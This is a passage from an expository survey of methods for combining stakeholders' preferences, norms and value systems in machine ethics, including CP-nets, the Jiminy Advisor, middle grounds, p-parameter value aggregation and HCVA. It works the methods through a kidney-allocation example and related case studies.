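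Greene and colleagues also ask whether a system could treat ethical principles as the preferences of one more "dummy agent", but leave the question open. In the kidney example, this would make a principle too weak. If the hospital adds a sixth voter with the ranking LWB to the five stated rankings, B ties with both L and W at three votes each. With five thousand stakeholders, one extra vote would hardly ever matter. The hospital could give the dummy agent more votes, but then it would have to decide how large a majority could override the principle.

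Hard constraints have the opposite problem. Greene and colleagues point out that a strict rule sometimes produces an unacceptable result, and sometimes gives no guidance because the people who wrote it did not foresee the situation. A hospital that bans any use of patients' drinking habits would have to ignore drinking even if it made a particular transplant likely to fail. Aristotle thought a good judge needs the virtue of equity, which lets her correct or supplement the law in such cases. Greene and colleagues list how to build equity into a machine as a research topic. They suggest, among other options, a system that makes both a rule-based judgement and a cost-benefit judgement and learns when to rely on each. Their paper is a research proposal, with no finished algorithm or experiment.

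### Conditional preferences and distance from a moral ordering

After constraints remove some options, the system still has to order the rest, and a full ranking may be too long to write down. If a policy has ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible policies. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, describes preferences more compactly as a graph. Each node is a feature, and an arrow from one feature to another means that a person's preference about the second depends on the first. Each feature has a table of preferences that hold when everything else stays the same. In Loreggia and colleagues' example, someone prefers red wine to white if the meal includes meat.

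Suppose a kidney policy has two features: whether it penalises drinking, and whether it orders patients otherwise by life years or by waiting time. A stakeholder states three preferences:

- She would rather penalise drinking than ignore it.
- If the policy penalises drinking, she prefers life years to waiting time.
- If the policy ignores drinking, she prefers waiting time to life years.

The system compares policies by looking for "worsening flips", which change one feature to a value that she likes less. Starting from her favourite policy, each flip in this chain makes things worse for her:

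penalise, life years → penalise, waiting time → ignore, waiting time → ignore, life years

Three statements have therefore ranked all four policies. Now suppose that she morally endorses ignoring drinking and keeps her other two preferences. Her endorsed ranking is:

ignore, waiting time → ignore, life years → penalise, life years → penalise, waiting time

She has reversed one of the three statements, but four of the six pairs of policies have switched order. If she had reversed only the last statement, one pair would have switched order. Another pair would have had no order, because no chain of flips would connect its two policies.

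This complicates a proposal by Loreggia and colleagues to compute Sen's ranking of rankings by choosing a reference "moral CP-net" and measuring how far other people's preferences are from it. Small differences between two CP-nets can produce many reversals in the rankings, so a distance that only counted changed statements could be very misleading. In 2017 they wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had adequately explored the problem.

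With only three kidney rules, the hospital can skip the graph and use Kemeny distance on the rankings themselves. If LWB is the moral ordering, the stated rankings have these distances:

| Stated ranking | Stakeholders | Distance from LWB |
|---|---|---|
| LWB | Fourth | 0 |
| WLB | Fifth | 1 |
| BLW | First and second | 2 |
| BWL | Third | 3 |

This measurement, unlike an induced hyper-preference, starts from a moral ordering, so it can place a person's own stated ranking low without her having to rank anything else.

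But the fifth stakeholder also ranks as less moral than the fourth in the table because he puts waiting time above life years, an order people can reasonably disagree about. He is as far from the moral ordering as someone with the ranking LBW, who would use blame before waiting time. If the hospital's only moral objection is to using blame, its moral ordering should leave life years and waiting time tied.

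CP-nets cannot represent every possible ordering. When no feature depends on itself through a loop of arrows, finding the best option is fast, but comparing two particular options can take a very long time. Loreggia and colleagues warn that this delay may be unacceptable when a machine has to choose quickly between two disastrous options.

### The Jiminy Advisor

All of these methods work from a single moral code, but *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) starts with several that conflict. It describes a component, called Jiminy, that gives a machine moral recommendations. Each stakeholder has an "avatar" in Jiminy, a set of norms the stakeholder supplied in advance, because the machine may have to decide too fast for stakeholders to send it their views (*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, 2026).

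A norm describes what the stakeholder thinks should happen, so it is closer to an endorsed preference than to a stated one. The first stakeholder in the kidney example could give the norm "do not penalise blamed patients" without mentioning that she would enjoy seeing them penalised.

The main example is a smart speaker in Norway that has recorded its users and found signs of a serious danger to society. It has three stakeholders:

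- The law requires the device to comply with the law. It also requires anyone doing business legally in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation.
- The user wants devices that collect data to protect privacy, and devices that discover a grave threat to report it.
- The manufacturer wants the device to collect data without permission when it detects such a threat. Its norms also state that being a registered company in Norway counts as doing business legally there.

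The Jiminy turns these norms into arguments, such as "the speaker collects data, so it should protect privacy". An argument can defeat another if their conclusions conflict and it has at least equal priority. The Jiminy then looks for the largest sets in which no argument defeats another and every outside argument that defeats a member is itself defeated by a member. If several sets remain and their obligations conflict, there is still a dilemma, and the Jiminy moves to the next step.

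| Step | What the Jiminy does | What it could recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considers each stakeholder separately | Comply with the law (law); protect privacy (user); collect data without permission (manufacturer) |
| 2 | Puts everyone's arguments together | Collect data and report the threat; or protect privacy |
| 3 | Lets arguments combine norms from different stakeholders | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report; or collect data and report; or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
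| 4 | Gives some stakeholders priority | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report |

In step 1, the user's own norms conflict. The model lets the argument for privacy defeat the argument for reporting, but not the reverse, so only privacy survives. In step 2, the manufacturer's argument defeats the one for privacy, which reinstates the user's argument for reporting. In step 3, the manufacturer's norm about registration establishes that it does business in Norway, which triggers the law's norm about the GDPR. Pooling the stakeholders' knowledge increases the number of options from two to three.

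In step 4, the Jiminy applies its own priority rules. If the speaker collects data, the law takes priority over the manufacturer, and if there is a threat, the law takes priority over the user. The arguments for complying with the law and the GDPR now defeat the manufacturer's argument, and the argument for privacy is defeated too. No undefeated argument against reporting remains.

Liao and colleagues also give a version that needs no priority rules. They replace the GDPR norm with a legal permission for companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. Permissions have priority over obligations in their system because they represent exceptions. In step 3, this permission defeats both the argument for privacy and the argument for collecting data without permission, so the speaker complies with the law and reports the threat. It seems odd that permission not to protect privacy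 counts against collecting data secretly. The result depends on a list of which conclusions conflict, which all the stakeholders have to share, and whoever writes that list can decide the outcome without stating a moral principle.

Liao and colleagues do not want the machine to judge morality by majority rule, and their system ignores how many people share an argument. In the kidney example, four stakeholders endorse a ranking with B last and one endorses a ranking with B first. If these positions were expressed as the norms "penalise blamed patients" and "do not penalise them", they would defeat each other, leaving a dilemma for the Jiminy until a priority rule favoured one side. Ignoring the number of supporters protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also gives one determined person as much influence as everyone else combined.

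An advantage over voting is that the system can explain its decisions. It can tell the user that it reported the threat because an argument based on the law overrode the only argument against reporting it.

### Middle grounds between incompatible preferences

Another approach gives no stakeholder priority and looks only for statements that everyone might accept. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, define a middle ground as a set of statements that meets five conditions:

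1. The statements are consistent and rule something out.
2. If all the stakeholders' statements are consistent together, the middle ground is equivalent to all of them.
3. Each statement in the middle ground is compatible with every single statement that any stakeholder has made.
4. Each statement follows from what at least one stakeholder has said.
5. No stronger set of statements meets the other four conditions.

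One example comes from the Moral Machine. One participant would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs. Another prefers the opposite. George and Ozaki suggest weakening the first participant's claim until both could accept it: saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children with no dogs. The second participant may have chosen as she did because of the dogs.

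They prove that a middle ground may not exist. Suppose two kidney patients have both waited a long time, and one stakeholder says that the patient who would gain few years of life has at least as strong a claim as the one who would gain many. In their proof, this implies that only waiting time matters to her. If another stakeholder says the equivalent about life years, no consequence of either view is compatible with the other view.

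There may also be more than one middle ground. Suppose the first person puts a long wait above a large benefit, and having children above being young, while the second person reverses both comparisons. One middle ground can contain the statement that a parent with a long wait should come before a young patient with a large benefit, and another can contain the opposite. Each statement is compatible with either of the opposing person's two comparisons on its own, which is all that condition 3 requires, but not with both together. Each result takes one person's side, so "middle ground" describes it poorly.

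The first stakeholder's two rankings, BLW and LWB, share only one comparison, that L is better than W, so this is their middle ground when the definition is applied as if two people had given them. The hospital learns which of the uncontroversial rules she prefers, but not what to do about B. The five stakeholders together have no middle ground on either their stated or their endorsed rankings, because each comparison is disputed by at least one of them. George and Ozaki accept that a middle ground may not be enough to base a decision on. Its purpose is to keep some agreement among all the stakeholders, which a vote does not guarantee.

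### Screening public opinion

A designer can also collect public opinion first and use moral principles to decide what to do with it. In what Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) call "collective reflective equilibrium in practice", public attitudes are one input to a deliberation aimed at coherence between those attitudes and competing ethical principles. The attitudes should have more influence where people can reasonably disagree than where there is an ethical consensus. On this view, the hospital could let the public choose between L and W but give much less weight to public support for B, provided the hospital is right that B falls outside reasonable disagreement.

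Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, propose instead asking the public about concrete cases and using machine learning to extract a principle from the answers. Their method, inductive logic programming, searches for a logical rule that fits every case where people preferred an action and none where they rejected it. They think broad codes of ethics give little help when values conflict, and that expert committees tend to become vague then too. The German committee on automated vehicles, for instance, wrote both that reducing the number of injuries "may be justifiable" and that offsetting victims against one another is prohibited.

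They illustrate this with a robot that cares for a patient who refuses her medicine. The robot can accept her decision or notify a doctor, and it has duties to minimise harm, maximise benefit and respect her autonomy. For each action, an integer records how far it satisfies or violates each duty. From a set of judged cases, the method might learn this principle:

The machine should notify the doctor if doing so is at least 1 point better at preventing harm, or if it is at least 2 points better for benefit and at most 1 point worse for autonomy.

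The robot accepts a patient's refusal if the medicine only relieves symptoms and the gain is small, but calls the doctor if skipping it would harm the patient. People can read this rule and object to it, which is much harder with a neural network that has learned from the same answers.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the public can be biased or badly informed, and that a majority can impose its interests on a minority. Their method gives only limited protection against this, because it derives the principle from the same opinions the principle is supposed to constrain. If most participants penalise drinkers and the cases include drinking as a feature, the method will produce a principle that penalises drinkers. The main screening happens earlier, when somebody chooses the features and duties. If the cases never mention drinking, the principle cannot take it into account, even if most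 participants would.

### Replacing, filtering and weighting in the kidney example

The hospital has three simple ways to let the stakeholders' moral views affect the result. It can replace each stated ranking with the endorsed one, filter out B and combine the stated rankings of L and W, or count both the stated and endorsed rankings with different weights.

Replacement again gives LWB, and filtering gives L first and W second. Both methods give the same answer about what the hospital should do first, and filtering takes less effort because nobody has to answer a second question.

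The two methods would disagree if four of the five stakeholders endorsed B, because replacement would adopt it and the filter would still forbid it. The filter also ignores the second stakeholder's considered view of B, while replacement counts that view even though it is outvoted. Which method is better depends on whether a hospital may penalise patients blamed for their illness when enough people sincerely approve. If this would be a serious injustice, as it might be if the patients had no real control over their illness, a filter is the safer choice. If the community should decide, a filter prevents it from doing so.

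For weighting, let the endorsed rankings have weight λ and the stated ones weight 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. B's margin over L (votes for B minus votes for L) is 1 on the stated rankings and −3 on the endorsed ones. The combined margin of B over L is:

(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−3) = 1 − 4λ

The margin of B over W is the same, and L beats W by 1 whatever λ is.

| Weight on endorsed rankings (λ) | Margin of B over L | Collective ranking |
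|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | BLW |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | BLW |
| 0.25 | 0 | B ties with L and with W |
| 0.5 | −1 | LWB |
| 1 | −3 | LWB |

The result changes at λ = 1/4, so a modest weight on people's moral views is enough to defeat B in this profile. The threshold varies between profiles. If 900 of a thousand stakeholders state a preference for B over L and 450 endorse it, the stated margin is 800 and the endorsed margin is −100, so B wins unless λ is above 8/9. A designer who chose λ = 1/2 as a fair compromise would then penalise the blamed patients, although most of the stakeholders think the hospital shouldn't.

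Using one weight for everybody is also a problem, because if λ is less than 1, the hospital gives some of the first stakeholder's vote to BLW, which she has asked it not to follow. Armstrong's proposal would let her choose her own weight. Let λ₁ and λ₃ be the weights that the first and third stakeholders choose. For each of the other three stakeholders, the two rankings agree about B, so the margin of B over L becomes 1 − 2λ₁ − 2λ₃. B loses to L whenever λ₁ and λ₃ add up to more than 1/2. If the first stakeholder chooses 0.6, B loses even if the third gives her moral view no weight.

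### Who chooses the principles

Every one of these methods depends on a choice that somebody has to make before the system can combine anything:

| Method | What someone has to choose | The authors' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference fusion | The ethical principles and their priorities | They should suit the setting and align with human values; no procedure for choosing them |
| Distance from a moral CP-net | The moral ordering | What people, or perhaps a majority of them, consider ethical |
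| Jiminy Advisor | Which stakeholder has priority, and when | It depends on the domain, and the model takes it as given |
| Middle grounds | The statements to reconcile | The stakeholders supply them |
| Principles learned from opinion | The preferable action in each case | Experts or members of the public |

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), which presents an earlier version of the Jiminy, describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where possessing it is illegal. The family's norms require the house to alert the parents and not the police. The manufacturer's norms favour protecting its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report, and legal norms require the house to alert the police. The arguments leave two possible decisions, and the system chooses between them by comparing the values behind each.

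Calling the police promotes legality and health. Not calling them promotes responsibility, privacy, the parents' autonomy, the good of consumers and health. The paper's democratic method of comparison ranks one set of values above another if, for every value in the second set, the first contains one at least as important. In the example, legality ranks highest and responsibility second, so the house calls the police. If responsibility ranked above legality, the house would leave the matter to the parents under the same method. Under the paper's elitist method, neither decision beats the other.

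Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply the values and priorities when they approve a system for sale, but they would let users set the order for systems that are not critical. They contrast a smart home with an aircraft autopilot, whose failure could kill hundreds of people, so the family could presumably set the order for its smart home. The family could then put responsibility first, which would defeat the law's argument in the case where the family has most reason to want that.

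Certification avoids that conflict of interest, but it lets a regulator make the decision that the stakeholders were supposed to make together. Liao and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that the system may need another layer of argument to rank the values. The stakeholders could disagree there too, and the system would again need a way to choose between them.

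## Combining value systems, and choosing the principle for combining them

The smart home called the police because legality ranked above responsibility, but the family might have ranked them the other way round. Some researchers therefore collect and combine each person's values, so that nobody has to accept a single ranking of values from a regulator. Collecting values also records why a person ranks options as she does, which the ranking of options leaves out.

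### What a value system contains

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, define a person's value system as three things:

- A set of values, such as fairness or freedom.
- Her judgements of actions. For each value and each action, one number from −1 to 1 gives how far performing the action promotes or demotes the value, and another does the same for not performing it.
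- Her preferences among the values. For each pair, a number from 0 to 1 gives how strongly she prefers the first value to the second, and 0.5 means that she is indifferent.

Each judgement needs two numbers, one for doing an action and one for not doing it, because their effects on a value can differ in size as well as sign. Repaying a debt may promote honesty only slightly, while refusing to repay it demotes honesty a great deal.

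People who share a value can still judge the same action differently. In the paper's example, Western mourners think wearing black to a funeral promotes respect, while Asian cultures may favour white.

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) extend the definition in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*. They make the context explicit by requiring both values relevant to the decision and a list of the alternatives. They also allow simpler entries, such as a plain ranking of the values, and their examples leave out the judgements about not acting.

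To get from a value system to a decision, one needs a formula. Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, use a weighted sum. If the values are years of life (Y) and equal treatment (E), the score of a rule is:

score = P(Y over E) × (judgement on Y) + P(E over Y) × (judgement on E)

The first and fourth stakeholders in the kidney example both endorse LWB. Their value systems could look like this, with invented numbers:

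| | First stakeholder | Fourth stakeholder |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y over E) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judgements of L on Y and E | 0.9 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| Judgements of W on Y and E | 0 and 0.8 | −0.2 and 0.5 |
| Judgements of B on Y and E | 0 and −0.9 | −0.2 and −0.5 |
| Scores of L, W and B | 0.63, 0.24, −0.27 | 0.68, 0.36, −0.44 |

The first stakeholder puts L on top because she cares most about years of life. The fourth cares most about equal treatment, and thinks that L provides it because a year counts the same whoever lives it. If she learned that L tends to favour the young and lowered that judgement from 0.7 to −0.3, L's score would drop to −0.12 and her ranking would become WLB, a change that a hospital couldn't have predicted from her original ranking alone.

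### One parameter, several kinds of consensus

To combine value systems, both papers by Lera-Leri and colleagues look for the one that is closest to everybody's. They do this twice, once for the judgements and once for the preferences among values. For a single entry, let xᵢ be person i's number, wᵢ her weight and x the consensus. The method chooses x to minimise:

U = (w₁|x₁ − x|ᵖ + w₂|x₂ − x|ᵖ + … + wₙ|xₙ − x|ᵖ)^(1/p)

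The parameter p determines how much large disagreements matter compared with small ones. At p = 1 the method minimises total disagreement, and at p = 2 the consensus is the average. As p grows, the largest disagreement matters more, and at p = ∞ it is the only one that counts. Following earlier work in social choice, Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian, and they call p the "ethical principle".

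Suppose that five stakeholders prefer years of life to equal treatment with strengths 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and have equal weight:

| p | Consensus | Total disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1.22 | 0.43 |
| ∞ | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.35 |

Four of the five stakeholders give more weight to equal treatment than to years of life, and so does the consensus up to p = 3. The consensus crosses 0.5 between p = 3 and p = 4, and beyond that point it gives more weight to years of life.

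The formula is less "utilitarian" at p = 1 and less "egalitarian" at p = ∞ than those names suggest. At p = 1, the consensus is the median, so it would stay at 0.3 if the fifth stakeholder's number rose from 0.9 to 1, whereas Harsanyi's utilitarian average would change. At p = ∞, the consensus is the midpoint between the lowest and highest answers, so the other three stakeholders have no influence.

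Lera-Leri and colleagues connect p = ∞ with John Rawls's principle of looking at society from the position of its worst-off member. But their formula protects the member whose opinion is furthest from the consensus. In a hospital, the worst-off person is more likely to be a patient who goes without a kidney, and her opinions may be close to the consensus.

### Energy policy in a Dutch municipality

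The first case study in the 2024 paper uses a Participatory Value Evaluation, an online consultation in which citizens divide points among policies and explain their choices. In 2020 the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked its residents about energy policy. Policymakers and a panel of 45 citizens had drawn up six options, and each participant divided 100 points among them. The most popular option was for the municipality to take the lead (29.05 points on average), followed by letting residents do it themselves (21.72). Becoming a major energy supplier came last (4.71).

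The designers of the consultation read the written explanations and chose the five values that people mentioned most: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. To work out each participant's value system, they needed a further method. One by Siebert and colleagues starts with a table of which values are relevant to which options, and corrects it for each participant using what she wrote. A value's importance to her is the total number of points she gave to the options it is relevant to. In the paper's example, a participant divides her points 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0, and her five values score 100, 90, 80, 80 and 70. Leadership and cooperation tie at 80, and the method ranks cooperation higher because she mentions it but not leadership.

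Lera-Leri and colleagues aggregated the value systems of 795 participants, all with equal weight. These are the consensus positions, where 1 is the top of the ranking and 5 the bottom:

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
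| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The egalitarian consensus is useless to the municipality because it ties all five values. With 795 people, somebody is likely to put any given value first and somebody else last, which makes the midpoint 3. The egalitarian consensus would reduce the largest disagreement from 3 places to 2, but raise the average disagreement by up to 8 per cent.

Both extremes also fail for the table of values and options. No entry had the support of more than half the participants, so at p = 1 every entry is 0 and no value counts as relevant to any option. At p = ∞ every entry is 0.5. Only the average is informative. It shows, for instance, that 45.2 per cent of participants connected leadership with the option in which the municipality takes the lead.

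The top ranking of cost-effectiveness also calls for some caution, because some of its lead may come from the starting table. Cost-effectiveness is the only value that the table marks as relevant to all six options, so anyone who divides her 100 points among them gives it the full 100 unless her written explanations lead to a correction.

### Religion and permissiveness in 34 countries

In the second case study, the "individuals" are 34 European countries, with data from the European Values Study, a large survey. Lera-Leri and colleagues use two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, divorce and same-sex parenthood. They measure a country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of its citizens who say religion is important in their lives. They take the judgements of the two actions for religiosity from religious citizens' opinions, and those for permissiveness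 from other citizens' opinions.

This is a crude way to measure values, since plenty of religious people are permissive, and the paper presents it as a simplified illustration. The effect of p is still easy to see. With each country weighted by its population, the consensus is:

| p | Preference for religiosity | Same-sex parenthood, judged by religiosity | Same-sex parenthood, judged by permissiveness |
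|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.521 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | −0.148 | −0.077 |

The preferred value changes between p = 2 and p = 3. If every country has the same weight instead, religiosity is preferred at each of these values of p, though at p = 1 only by 0.504 to 0.496.

The result at p = ∞ is 0.58 under both weightings, because weights drop out of the formula there. It lies halfway between Czechia (0.22) and Georgia (0.94). Germany, France and Britain, whose large populations made the result more permissive at p = 1, no longer affect it.

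Putting these numbers into Trevorrow and Ajmeri's weighted sum gives same-sex parenthood a score of 0.11 at p = 1, −0.03 at p = 2 and −0.12 at p = ∞. A system that acted on positive scores would therefore accept same-sex couples as parents under the "utilitarian" consensus and reject them under the "egalitarian" one, which treats distant opinions more equally.

### Who should choose p?

Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the choice of p to a decision-maker and suggest two ways to inform it. She can find the transition point, the value of p at which the consensus is equally far from the two extremes. This point is near 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data, so the same p can produce a consensus closer to one extreme in one problem and closer to the other in another. She can also plot how the average and the largest disagreement change as p rises.

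These aids describe what each choice would do. When the decision-maker picks a number, she answers the moral question of whether a smaller gap for the most distant person is worth a larger gap for everyone else. She may not notice this, because a setting of p = 2 looks technical and many analysts would take the average by default.

### Asking the stakeholders which principle to use

Trevorrow and Ajmeri want the stakeholders to choose the principle for combining their value systems, and call their method Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation (HCVA). In their example, Charlie is a utilitarian who would like a new metro station near his house. If the city builds stations only in its most crowded districts, which don't include his, the decision goes against his personal values but satisfies his utilitarian principle. A system given only his personal values would treat the decision simply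 as a loss for him.

HCVA works in three steps:

1. Each stakeholder states how strongly she prefers egalitarianism to utilitarianism, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The system aggregates these answers with p = 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on, until the result hardly changes. It averages all the results and picks the p whose own result is closest to that average.
3. It uses this p to aggregate everyone's value systems.

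Step 2 is odd because, as written, it responds to how people's answers are spread out, not to which principle they favour. If everyone reversed their answer, so that 0.9 for egalitarianism became 0.1, each result would flip, and so would their average, but the same p would still come closest. If the program follows the description, a society of egalitarians and a society of utilitarians could therefore end up with the same p.

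Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested HCVA on answers from the 2016 European Social Survey, grouped by country. They measured two values, tradition and hedonism, using questions about following customs and having a good time. The action was an EU-wide social benefit scheme. For the principle, they used agreement with the statement that in a fair society "differences in standards of living should be small", and counted disagreement as utilitarian.

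The survey question is a poor substitute for the one Trevorrow and Ajmeri needed. It concerns how equal people's lives should be, whereas p determines how to combine their opinions. A utilitarian may well want small differences in living standards, because money does more good for the poor, and someone who favours equal incomes may firmly believe in majority rule. Trevorrow and Ajmeri acknowledge that the question was not designed for this purpose.

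They compared HCVA with four other methods. Each country "voted" for the consensus closest to its own value system, first by naming a favourite and then by a Borda count:

| Method | p | First-place votes | Borda score | Median distance from the countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 4 | 27 | 0.318 |
| Egalitarian | 10 | 1 | 18 | 0.651 |
| Transition point | 2.2 | 7 | 70 | 0.062 |
| Several values of p at once | – | 1 | 39 | 0.076 |
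| HCVA | 2.5 | 10 | 76 | 0.114 |

HCVA won both votes, and it won again when Trevorrow and Ajmeri treated each respondent as a separate voter, with 23,004 first-place votes to 11,119 for the transition point. But the transition point has the smaller median distance, and it does not use people's principles. All five methods produced nearly the same consensus. The preference for tradition over hedonism was always between 0.35 and 0.37, and support for the benefit scheme was between −0.02 and 0, so the countries were voting on differences too small to affect most decisions.

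Trevorrow and Ajmeri also invented eight sets of principle preferences to see how HCVA would perform with other populations. The transition point did best on seven of them, and HCVA only on the set in which people's principles strongly favoured their own values.

The test behind this seemingly poor result is partly unfair to HCVA. The votes measure how close the consensus is to each country's personal values and leave out the country's principles. If Charlie sincerely wants the city to maximise total welfare even if it leaves him worse off, a method that does what he wants will score worse for doing so. Trevorrow and Ajmeri note that HCVA would come out ahead if the measures included principles. But that would unfairly favour HCVA, since only one other method in the comparison uses them.

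They also assume that people answer without considering how a principle would affect them, as if behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Without that assumption, someone who knows she is in a minority could claim to be an egalitarian to pull the consensus towards her own values.

### How a preference over principles differs from a hyper-preference

Charlie's principle resembles a hyper-preference in that it is a second attitude alongside his ordinary wishes and can lead him to accept a result he would otherwise rank low. But it ranks ways of combining his views with other people's, rather than the rankings he himself might have.

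Neither can replace the other. If the first stakeholder in the kidney example said she wanted the hospital to use majority rule, the hospital would still not know whether to count her as BLW or LWB, and if it counted the stated rankings, it would adopt BLW. The hospital could also know that she endorses LWB without knowing how much to protect the minority who disagree with her.

The second stakeholder endorses BLW but may also want the hospital to follow the majority, and the hospital might want to know both views. HCVA can include both, so the hospital would not have to combine them into a single ranking. It does need a rule for combining people's principles, and somebody has to choose that rule too.

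### Weighting ethical theories by their support

Another way to represent people's reasons is by the ethical theory they accept. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) starts from research on moral uncertainty, which gives each theory a "credence", a weight between 0 and 1. In the paper, this weight stands for the share of people who support the theory. Each action gets a score under every theory, and the system picks the action with the highest credence-weighted average score.

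Szabo and Modgil argue that the weights should also depend on the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, can save only one of two rooms. One contains scarce insulin that many patients may need, and the other contains an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism, with a credence of 0.6, favours saving the insulin. A rule-based theory, with a credence of 0.4, requires the robot to go where someone is in immediate danger.

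The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, which the robot has neither the time nor the computing power to predict well. The designer therefore gives utilitarianism a reliability of 0.1 for the room on the left and 1 for the room on the right. Multiplying credence by reliability, and rescaling so the weights add up to 1, reduces utilitarianism's weight for the left room from 0.6 to 0.13. A more cautious version uses the smaller of the two numbers instead of their product, which gives a weight of 0.2.

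With the cautious version, the scores are:

| | Utilitarian score | Rule-based score | Original weights | Adjusted weights | Result before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 1 | 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.6, then 0.2 |
| Right room | 0 | 3 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.2, then 1.2 |

The robot saves the patient, but it would have done so without the adjustment, because the rule-based theory gives her a 3 and utilitarianism gives the insulin only a 1. If both theories had used a 1, the right room would have scored 0.4, and the adjustment would have reversed the decision. The result depends on the reliability figures and on how one theory's points compare with another's, and somebody has to supply both.

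The adjustment can also violate weak Pareto, one of Arrow's conditions, applied here to theories instead of people. Szabo and Modgil give a case with two versions of utilitarianism. One scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and the other scores them 4 and 3. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, the left room gets 2.2 and the right room gets 2.61, so the robot goes right even though both theories score the left room higher.

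Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods, and they argue that it need not be a fault. They compare it with Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group disappears in the combined data. In their simplified account of admissions at Berkeley, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the overall rate for women was lower because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

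The comparison explains how the right room can get the higher score, but it doesn't justify choosing that room. Berkeley's overall rates correctly described how many people got in, whereas the robot has to choose a room, and the left one is better whichever theory is correct. The right room wins only because more of its score comes from the theory that assigns larger numbers. A designer could avoid this by using the same weights for both rooms, but she could then no longer treat a theory as reliable about one action and unreliable about another.

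### Learning value systems from behaviour

Surveys are slow and need a lot of human supervision. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want a machine to learn value systems by observing what people do. The machine first learns what each value means in a given setting, then how much weight each person gives it.

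In their example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly longer one on the highway:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 |

To learn such scores, the machine needs people to compare routes on one value at a time. They give each comparison a number between 0 and 1, because the trade-off with time depends on how much more sustainable the highway is, and a neural network is trained to produce scores that reproduce these numbers. In the example, the city route's number for sustainability is e⁻²·⁰ / (e⁻²·⁰ + e⁻¹·²), or about 0.31, where 0.5 would mean that the routes are equally sustainable.

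For the second task, the machine observes the driver's trips and adjusts the weights until a simulated driver with those weights would choose the same roads about as often. A driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability takes the highway, because it scores −5.4 and the city route scores −5.6. If a driver takes the city route instead, the machine infers that she cares at least 2.67 times as much about efficiency as about sustainability.

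Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues evaluate the method on two simulations. In one, firefighters weigh professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, drivers who care to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency cross a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai. Because the researchers programmed the simulated people to act on their value systems, these tests can show whether the machine recovers the weights that guide behaviour, but not whether human behaviour comes from weights like these. The researchers plan to examine that in future work.

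### Do inferred values inherit the faults of choices?

The obvious objection is that people often fail to act on their values. Seth Baum's environmentalist, who drives fast but thinks she should save energy, would take the city route when she is in a hurry, and the machine would record that she cares little about sustainability. In the kidney example, the machine would attribute a "value" of penalising drinkers to someone who regularly picks the lighter drinker but thinks he shouldn't. Recording these choices as values may do more harm than recording them as preferences, because a designer who distrusts preferences may still think a machine ought to respect people's values.

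Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that people choose rationally and mainly on the basis of their values, and that nobody wants to work against a value. One could try to satisfy these assumptions by training the machine only on choices that express people's values. But someone would first have to identify those choices, which requires already knowing something about what people value, and the method was meant to find that out.

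A better reply is that explicit values are easy to correct. Other systems learn to imitate people without representing any values, so there is little to check. Here the environmentalist could look at her weights and tell the system they are wrong. This helps only if the system shows her the weights and gives her correction priority over her driving record.

The Dutch study partly does this, because what people write can override what their points imply. Suppose a participant gives points to energy storage and cites cooperation as her reason, although the starting table does not connect cooperation with storage. The method then marks cooperation as relevant to storage for her and removes cost-effectiveness. But it still treats her explanation as the reason for her choice. If she wrote that she had chosen selfishly and hoped the municipality would ignore her, the method could not record that.

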